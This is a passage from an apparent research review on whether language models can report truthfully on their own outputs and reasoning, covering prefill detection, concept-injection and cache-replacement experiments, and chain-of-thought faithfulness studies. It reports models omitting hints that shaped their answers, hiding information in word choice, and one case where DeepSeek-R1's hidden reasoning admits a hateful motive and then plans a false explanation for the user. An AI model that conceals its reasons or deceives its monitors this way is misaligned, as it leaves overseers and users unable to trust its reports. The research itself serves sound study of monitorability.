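Asking for the report in a separate conversation from the choices rules out self-inference from earlier answers, because those answers are not in the model's context. It also rules out stored-state retrieval, because the new conversation contains no activations from the choices. Direct translation is harder to rule out, but it would have to turn a disposition to choose between flats into five separate numbers.

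The main remaining possibility is that the model retrieves a fact about itself that it learned in training. Training it to choose low ceilings for Macbeth may also have taught it that Macbeth dislikes high ones, and it could repeat this without using whatever produces its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is the causal bypassing that Morris and Plunkett describe.

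More training in accurate reporting does not solve this problem. It improved the models' reports even for 100 new agents whose preferences they had never learned, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. However, the new agents' preferences came from the models' own assumptions about what such characters would like, so common sense could guide both the choices and the reports. The random weights in the first experiment had prevented this.

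Singh and colleagues add that an outsider could estimate the weights by asking the model to make enough choices, as the researchers did. The model has an advantage only over someone who sees a single conversation.

A better test would change only the part of the network that produces the choices, much as Tang and colleagues overwrote the values of single neurons. If the reported weights changed accordingly, the report would depend on the disposition and not just on a separate description of it. Only OpenAI could run this test on GPT-4o, because the model's parameters are not public. Even a positive result would concern Macbeth's general preference for low ceilings, and would not show whether the model could report what had decided one particular choice.

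## Whether a model can tell its own words from words put in its mouth

A model can infer from a conversation that it is preoccupied with bridges only if it wrote the answers that mention them. It therefore has to judge first whether those answers are its own. People seldom have to make this judgement about their own speech, although Lind's participants often accepted words that the equipment had substituted for theirs. Language models often have to make it, because their context regularly contains other people's words, sometimes as a prefill in the model's own turn.

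### The label on a turn

A model's simplest clue to which words are its own is the formatting that marks whose turn it is. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the same text in the model's turn, in the user's turn or in a system message, where developers usually put instructions. They asked 25 open-weight models who had written it. Qwen3.8-27B attributed the text to itself with a probability of 0.77 when it appeared in the model's turn, and of at most 0.07 elsewhere. Seven of the 25 models showed this pattern, though they had not necessarily generated the text.

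In 13 of the models, the activations for text in the model's own turn differed markedly from those for the same text in the other two places. These 13 included all seven models that claimed the text in their own turns as theirs. The researchers edited this difference in six of the seven. When they gave text in the model's turn the values it would have had in the user's turn, the models almost entirely stopped claiming it. The reverse edit made models claim a user's message, though the size of this effect varied widely.

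The edits also changed how some models played a guessing game. In one message, the writer announced having set the secret number, and the model had to work out whether to guess or wait for a guess. The edits could change which role the model took, even though nobody asked it who had written the message.

For these models, "I wrote this" largely means "this is in my turn". A prefill has the same label as an answer the model wrote, so the model needs other evidence to detect the prefill.

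### Two ways to check

Suppose a user asks a model what word comes to mind when it reads "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and the word "bread" appears as its answer. Lindsey describes two ways the model could judge whether the word was its own. It could reread the exchange and work out what it would have said, which might be "time". Or it could consult the prediction it made just before the answer, which Lindsey calls its intention. Traces of that prediction may remain in the KV cache. The model could also draw on anything between the raw words and the finished prediction.

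The first method requires no memory of the earlier moment, and anyone who knew the model's habits well could use it too. The second method retrieves a stored state.

Models do use writing habits to recognize their own text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had models choose between harmless alternatives, such as independent and blockbuster video games. They inserted text into the models' turns and asked whether anything in those turns came from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9 to 35% of the insertions that went against its usual preference, and never flagged an untouched answer. Anthropic's models detected inserted reasoning much more often after a different model had rephrased it. Detection fell when the inserted text imitated examples of the model's own answers.

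Other cues had little to do with writing. In records of coding tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Testing software had left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags when it explained its verdicts. Removing the tags changed how often models disowned the messages. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at recognising its own coding records but close to chance on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern. Results also depended on how the question was worded, and with the most helpful prompt Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

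Recognising one's own writing is also easier with some knowledge of the context. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) tested whether a model's own writing could be recognised by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text. Without the prompt, this method did not consistently do better than chance for Llama models. This is understandable, since "haggis" is an unlikely first word for most texts but a likely one for an answer about Scottish food.

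### Making a model claim "bread"

Lindsey looked for evidence of the second method. Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked which word the sentence brought to mind, and inserted a random word as the model's answer. When then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", models usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the exchange while injecting the concept of the inserted word at the tokens of the sentence before the answer. When the inserted word was "bread" and the injected concept was bread, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had meant to say the word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the injections made the model disown the inserted word less often. The conversation's text was the same with or without the injection, so the model was not judging from the text alone.

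An injection might make a model accept anything, so Lindsey also injected the concepts of unrelated words. The matching concept reduced apologies more than the unrelated ones did. Lindsey also tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten it. In another test, Lindsey injected the matching concept after the answer, while the model was reading the question of whether it had meant the word. This did not have a similar effect, so it was not enough for the concept of bread to be active when the model gave its verdict.

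The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting about two-thirds of the way through, where Opus 4.1 was best at detecting injected thoughts, had no useful effect here. The model therefore seems to use different mechanisms to report a planted concept and to check whether it meant a word. Lindsey suggests that some attention heads compare the word with the earlier prediction, but did not test this.

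When the model claimed the word, it also made up a reason for thinking of it. In one published example, the reason was plausible and the model stated it confidently. In the bread example, the model offered an explanation, acknowledged that it was bizarre, and backed away from it. Lindsey still counted this as a claim because the model had first said that the word was intentional. The invented reasons suggest that even if the claim comes from a stored state, the model can produce the accompanying explanation by looking at the sentence and the word and finding a way to connect them.

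It is less clear that the stored state is an intention. Lindsey injected the concept at the tokens of the sentence, not at the position where the model was about to choose its answer. When the user asked about the word, the model may have attended to the sentence, which the injection had linked to bread, and classified "bread" as a natural response. The controls do not exclude this, because a model can copy a sentence correctly while associating it with an unrelated concept, and an injection after the answer leaves the activations at the sentence unchanged.

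### More certain after its own text

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that a model's predictions also differ depending on whether it is reading its own text. They measured this by output entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives token *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ, the entropy is:

*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is zero when a model assigns all its probability to one next token and about 0.69, using natural logarithms, when it splits the probability evenly between two. G. and Lindsey had five models answer the same 20 questions, such as what causes thunder and lightning, then measured each model's entropy while it read every model's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The difference was about 0.1 to 0.4 for models with around 70 billion parameters but almost absent at 2 billion. A version of Llama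 that had not been trained as an assistant did not show this difference.

G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition. However, a model may simply be more certain when a text develops as it expected, whoever wrote it. The surprise of a token is *S* = −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model had given it. When the researchers added single tokens to fixed texts, the entropy changed by a proportion that roughly followed a straight line:

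Δ*H*/*H* ≈ *a*(*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*

Entropy is the average surprise of tokens drawn from the model's own predictions, so *S* − *H* measures how much more surprising a token is than expected. Because the constant *a* is positive, unexpected tokens make the next prediction less certain. The constant *β* was close to zero for web pages but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Steering the model's internal representation of surprise also raised or lowered entropy.

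This mechanism doesn't require the model to judge who wrote the answer. An inserted answer that was as probable under the model as its own would presumably have a similar effect. If the inserted answer were word for word what the model would have written, the effect would have to be the same, since identical text gives an identical cache.

### Changing the request after the answer

In another experiment, G. and Lindsey compared an answer with a plan that the model had made before writing. They gave Llama 3.1 70B open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 answers to such a request, it returned to the same few topics much more often than the version without assistant training did, so it seems to settle on a topic before its first word. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher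 after the open request than after a request to describe haggis.

The researchers then told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer the request, examine its answer, and give a verdict. Before the verdict, they replaced the cache entries at the user's tokens with entries from the paired request. For example, they replaced the entries for the open request about food with those for "Describe haggis". They left the text of the conversation and the cache entries for the answer unchanged.

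| Start of the answer | Cache entries for the request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | Original | Not inserted |
| The model's own | Replaced | Inserted, in 8 of 8 topics |
| Inserted | Original | Inserted, with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in five topics |
| Inserted | Replaced | Inserted, with a probability of 0.16 in one of these topics and below 0.01 in the other four |

The figure of 8 out of 8 counts every topic in which the replacement worked at one or more of the moments the researchers tried. Replacing the entries at the first token of the answer worked in five topics. Replacing them after the answer was complete, just before the model began to examine it, could also change the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare its answer with the stored entries only when it has to give a verdict.

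G. and Lindsey interpret the entries at the user's tokens as a store of the model's intention. But those entries also represent what the user asked for. Suppose the model chose to write about pizza, and the cache then indicates that the user had asked about haggis. An essay on pizza would now be a strange reply, and the model could conclude, without consulting any intention, that someone had tampered with it. The same explanation works in the other direction, because "Haggis is" is a good start to a description of haggis.

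This objection does not explain why the model flagged "Haggis is" after the open request, since haggis is a food and so fits the request. The model may have flagged the words because it had planned a different topic, or because of their style, if it would normally have begun by announcing its choice. A better test would keep the request the same and change only the topic the model had planned.

The verdict and the change in entropy come from different mechanisms. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into the part that lay along the model's representations of entropy and surprise, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore become less certain after an inserted passage and still call the passage its own.

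This may help to explain two earlier findings that seem to conflict. According to G. and Lindsey, other researchers had found that models prefer their own text mainly because they find it probable, while a separate study found that probability poorly predicted what a small Llama model said about authorship. Both findings can be right if a model's preference and its statements about authorship have different causes.

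The reasons that Llama gives for its verdicts are also doubtful. In a published example without any replacement, it judged that someone had inserted the start of its answer, and gave as its reason that a phrase about a summer sky was more elaborate than its usual language. The instructions had told it to look for changes of style, but the replacement experiments changed its verdict without changing the style of the text. Like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings, the model may cite a plausible reason that had little to do with its decision.

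### "I would have said this" and "I said this"

Both of Lindsey's methods tell a model how likely it was to produce a word, which is evidence about whether it did. Suppose that half of all answers are insertions. Let *p* be the probability the model gave to a word, and *q* the probability that someone inserting an answer would choose it. The probability that the word is the model's own is then:

*P*(own) = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

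If an experimenter picks one of 50 words at random, *q* is 0.02. A model that had given "bread" a probability of 0.0001 should put the chance that the word was its own at about 0.5%. If it had given the word a probability of 0.6, the chance would be 97%. But if the experimenter picks words exactly as the model would, *q* equals *p* and the chance is always 50%. The model can't use the fact that it would have said a word to work out whether it actually said it.

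The formula also shows why the injected model's mistake is understandable. The injection made "bread" seem like a word the model had been likely to say, and such words are usually its own. The model reasonably but wrongly inferred from this altered evidence that the word was its own.

The experiment shows that the claim of authorship depends on the altered state, but not that this state is a record of having spoken. Suppose a woman cannot remember locking her front door, but remembers meaning to, and concludes that she locked it. If someone gave her a false memory of meaning to lock the door, she would claim to have locked it when she had not. Her claim depends on the memory, but the memory is of an intention, which she could have had without locking the door. Singh and colleagues make the general point that a state is not about another state merely because the two vary together.

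A model makes its prediction before the software picks a word, and the prediction is the same whichever word is picked, so it cannot be a record of what the model said. The cache does not record who chose the word either. Li and colleagues mention that animals have an internal signal, called corollary discharge, that marks what they have produced themselves. It allows a singing cricket to suppress its response to its own chirps. The closest thing an ordinary transformer has is the label on its turn, but text prefilled by someone else carries the same label.

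Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say the word, and a stored intention is relevant to that question. After the injection, the model may have been more disposed to say "bread". But "I meant to say that" normally implies that the intention produced the word. Here the experimenter produced it, and the intention only happened to match. A man who is reaching for a doorbell when a short circuit makes it ring will think that he rang it. He did intend to ring it, but his intention didn't cause the ring. The model cannot determine from a stored intention alone whether that intention caused anything.

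For some self-reports, the weaker judgement is enough. If a steered model correctly judges that it would have written a passage full of references to bridges, the passage is evidence of its preoccupation with them even if someone else typed it. A report on the sampling temperature needs the stronger judgement, because a sentence is evidence of the temperature only if the model wrote it at that setting. Comparing the sentence with stored predictions could mislead the model. The erratic sentences that best reveal a high temperature contain many words the model had rated unlikely, so they are the ones it has most reason to conclude it didn't write.

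## Whether a chain of thought shows a model its own reasoning

A passage can mislead a model even when the model is confident that it wrote it. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, its chain of thought is the obvious place to look, if the software has not deleted it. What the model can learn from that text depends on the text's role in producing the answer.

### Three roles for the same text

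A model may do its reasoning in the text of its chain of thought. Suppose a model has to multiply 4,817 by 362, which it cannot do in a single forward pass. It writes the partial products 9,634, 289,020 and 1,445,100 and then adds them. If it later says that it added three partial products, it is describing steps that it carried out in the text, so when it reads the text, it is reading the very state it reports. Similarly, Comșa and Shanahan discuss Gemini's claim to have revised its poem until it felt right, and they accept that such a claim might make sense for a model that reasons in writing before it answers.

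In other cases the text is an effect of reasoning in the activations. Halfway through a chemistry problem, a model's activations may begin to favour a different answer, and the model writes "Wait, that can't be right." The remark is evidence of the change. If the model later reports that it had doubts, it is inferring them from the remark.

A chain of thought may also justify an answer that the model had already chosen. A model that has read that a professor favours option A may choose A at once and then write a scientific argument for it. If it later reports that the argument convinced it, that report is false, unless by luck the points in the argument had already influenced its choice.

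A single chain of thought can play all three roles in different places. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that it can also be necessary without being informative. Writing gives a model more computation, which it may need even if the words don't express what it computes. In principle, a model could write a row of dots and do useful computation at those positions. It could also hide information in its choice or order of words. Deleting such text would make the answer worse, even though the text's ordinary meaning doesn't explain how the model reached it.

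### How early the model has its answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, had their answers before their chains of thought revealed them. The researchers predicted the final answer at many points in each chain of thought, using three methods. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, and they asked another model which answer, if any, the text had indicated so far.

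On a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the probe and the interruption predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader of the text could not until much later. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on the recall questions and only 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its text revealed the answer later than its activations did.

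The reader could decline to predict, which discouraged it from working out the answer itself, so some of its delay may come from text that pointed to an answer without stating it. But when the researchers stopped the models once the probe was confident enough, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions with similar accuracy, so most of that text can't have been needed to reach the answer.

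Remarks such as "wait" were more informative. They appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, though the evidence was mixed on whether the remark and the shift happened at the same time. A model that finds such a remark in its chain of thought can infer that it was unsure at some point in the response, but not exactly when.

### Altering a step

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought affects a model's answer by changing the text. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning short or removed steps, and found that models' answers sometimes did not depend on it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that the small model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in several steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from the altered step.

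| Questions | Accuracy without interference | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Harder reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The model depended more on its working as the questions became harder for it. The kind of alteration mattered much less overall. When Jia and Mu changed numbers in multistep arithmetic problems from the hardest set, the model went wrong 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% when they changed numbers in school mathematics.

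A model may follow a false step even when the text doesn't carry out its reasoning. Among the general knowledge subjects, the rate of following false steps ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Questions about global facts presumably require more recall than calculation, and a model that doesn't know a fact has little reason to reject a confident false statement about it. The arithmetic result is better evidence that the text carries out the reasoning, because a changed number can enter the next calculation directly.

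A model that recovers from a false step may still use its working, since it may notice the error and calculate again from the question. Jia and Mu tried to separate ignoring a step from correcting it, but the proportions depended heavily on how they instructed the model that classified the responses. They also found that a small model trained for reasoning followed altered steps less often. Such a model may attend closely to its working but depend less on any one line of it.

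### Hints that the working leaves out

Other researchers plant something that influences a model's answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies ...*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt revealed the user's outlook, such as whether they were liberal or conservative. This information appeared in the user's message or in a software tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw emails, notes or browsing history.

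The researchers then counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user's outlook, looking only at answers that followed that outlook. For all 15 models, such records were more common when the cue was in the user's message than when it came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They were also more common for summaries than for raw material. Difficulty reading the cues does not explain the omissions well, since the 11 models tested on this identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

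Instructing the models to say how each source had shaped their answer narrowed the difference between messages and tools in seven models but widened it in four. In four of those seven, the difference narrowed mostly because the models tailored more answers to users' messages without recording that they had done so.

The design builds on earlier work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who gave reasoning models hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some types of hints as little as 25% of the time. Jia and Mu put the rate for reasoning models in that study below 20%. Such figures depend on how the responses are classified. In *Lie to Me* (2026), two automatic methods of classifying the same kind of data gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%.

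*Lie to Me* also compared models' chains of thought with the answers that users see. By a rough keyword count, GPT-OSS 120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its chains of thought but in none of its answers. A model may therefore have a record of a hint to consult even when its answer does not mention it.

### Clues that are too hard to use silently

A model has little need to write about a hint that it can use without written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by giving three models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues of varying difficulty that revealed the answers. One clue hid the number 4,056 in a line of code that added 4,002 to the length of a line of dummy Latin.

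When a clue was too complex for the models to decipher without written reasoning, they nearly always either mentioned it or showed the main steps of deciphering it. Out of 21,272 such runs, METR found three in which a model plausibly did neither. The result is strong, but the models were often unwilling to use clues, so METR had to encourage them with an unnatural prompt. The prompt may also have made them more open about using the clues.

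METR counted a model as faithful here even if it misdescribed where the steps came from. In METR's hypothetical example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, and later adds 7 to reach 23. It shows the full calculation but invents the dream. Under a stricter standard that required models to acknowledge the clue, they were unreliable even when the clues were complex. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

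Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. It is also considerably better at controlling what it writes in one. METR's result covers only reasoning that a model can't do without writing it out, so it may apply to fewer of Astra's answers than of the 2025 models' answers.

### Why Saturn?

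An example with invented numbers shows what a model can learn from a chain of thought that doesn't mention a hint. A user asks which planet has the shortest day, with Saturn as option A and Jupiter as option B, and adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. The correct answer is Jupiter. The model chooses Saturn in 10 of 100 runs without this hint and in 80 of 100 with it. If the hint never makes the model switch away from Saturn, 70 of those 80 answers (87.5%) would have been different without it.

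In a typical run, the model writes that gas giants spin fast, that Saturn is the most flattened planet, and that flattening is a sign of rapid rotation. It concludes that the answer is A, Saturn. When the user asks why it chose Saturn, the model rereads this and replies that the planet's flattened shape suggested a short day. The reply matches its chain of thought, but in most runs the model would not have chosen Saturn without the professor's opinion.

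This could have happened in two ways. The hint may have fixed the answer, and the argument only justified it. Or the hint may have led the model to think about Saturn's shape instead of Jupiter's ten-hour day, and the argument then produced the answer. In that case the model's reply is true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why the model thought of that argument.

Researchers could test this by removing the professor's hint and giving the model the same argument without its conclusion. If the model still chose Saturn about 80 times in 100, the argument would be enough to produce the answer. If the number fell back to 10, the argument probably contributed nothing. They could also keep the hint and replace the argument with one for Jupiter, to see whether the hint alone was enough to make the model choose Saturn. The model cannot distinguish these possibilities by rereading the text,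 because it is the same in each case.

The model could do better by using evidence outside its working. The professor's remark is still in the conversation, and a model with information about how often models defer to experts could say that the remark had probably influenced it. Missing steps can also be evidence. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the models' working and answers without the clues, and o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2% of the runs without one. A model could examine its own working in the same way, but this would still be self-inference, and an outsider could do it equally well.

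Activations may contain more direct evidence. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint. The probes made this prediction before the model had written any reasoning, and did as well as a monitor that read the entire chain of thought. As the injection experiments showed, the presence of this information in a model's activations does not mean the model can use it in a self-report.

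### When the cause is in the working

In the Saturn example, the working omits the cause. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which the working contains the cause, in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which nearly always included Einstein. They inserted a reason for leaving out the expected item into the model's hidden working. The reason was either extreme, such as a hatred of humans, or plausible, such as the misuse of Einstein's name by pseudoscientific groups. They then asked the model why the item was missing.

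| Model | Reason inserted | Lists that still included the item | Replies that admitted the inserted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The inserted text clearly influenced the lists, but the models seldom disclosed the extreme reasons. The last column somewhat understates how often the models disclosed a reason, because it seems to cover all the lists, including those that still contained the item. If every disclosure came from a list without the item, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the plausible reasons for about 63% of such lists.

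A model can read its own working correctly and still give a false explanation, so the false explanations do not show that the models failed to find the cause. In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its hidden working that it recalled excluding Einstein out of resentment toward humanity. It then wrote that it could not reveal this and planned an explanation based on the dates of Einstein's work. The hidden text gave a fairly accurate account of why Einstein was missing, but the reply to the user did not.

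### Whether models notice edited reasoning

DeepSeek-R1's account of its resentment was wrong in one respect, because the researchers had written the hateful sentence. A model that uses its chain of thought to explain itself needs to notice when someone has edited the text. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) edited the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on mathematics problems and found that the models rarely mentioned the edits. The models noticed more often when an edit contradicted their instructions or affected a decision.

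Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, using four open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. They edited half of the chains of thought and warned the models of possible edits. Accuracy at detecting edits was usually only a little above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of a chain or replaced all of it with another model's. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

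When Napa and colleagues told the models what kind of edit to look for and asked where it was, the models found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5 to 89.5% of the time. For a deleted or paraphrased step, the success rate was in the low single digits. The models were about as good at detecting edits to another model's working as edits to their own.

This is unsurprising, because after a prefill the model has no activations from its original working. It could detect a change only if the new text looked odd, and the model's own text can look odd too. Closed models may do better. With a helpful prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised most of the reasoning that Wang and colleagues inserted. Napa and colleagues could not test closed models, because the developers do not allow outsiders to prefill the working.

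### What differential explanation would require

When a model reports on its reasoning by reading its chain of thought, the report depends on its cause in two steps, like any self-inference. To meet Peacocke's condition, whatever decided the answer must determine the chain of thought by a function *f*, and the chain of thought must determine the report by a function *g*.

For *f* to do its part, different deciding factors must produce different working. In the Saturn example they don't, because the model writes the same argument whether the professor or the planet's shape decided the answer. Planted hints test for factors that the working omits. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test of the factors that the working mentions. Researchers change the prompt based on the factor described as decisive in the working, then check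 whether the answer changes as the working implies. A chain of thought could pass either test and fail the other, so it needs to pass both.

Some evidence suggests that the factors models mention often matter. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the mistakes other models made in predicting the best models' behaviour, and the researchers reached the same conclusion using chains of thought instead. But *f* also has to hold across the ordinary range of circumstances. In Gema and colleagues' study, models recorded the influence of a message much more often when it came from the user than when the same words came from a tool, so a report that would be trustworthy in a simple chat could be unreliable when the model has been reading someone's email.

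For *g* to work, the report has to follow the chain of thought, which DeepSeek-R1's explanation of the missing Einstein did not do. The chain of thought must also still be the text that led to the answer. If someone edits it afterwards, a model that reads it carefully will describe the edited text.

The condition is easiest to meet when the chain of thought carries out the reasoning, because the text then helps determine the answer. But the condition applies separately to each thing the model reports. The model in METR's invented example could reread its chain of thought and correctly report that it had multiplied 8 by 2 and added 7, since other numbers would have led to a different answer and a different report. The chain of thought also says that the numbers came to the model in a dream. If the model reported this too, it would be repeating the text just as accurately, but the report would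 be false.
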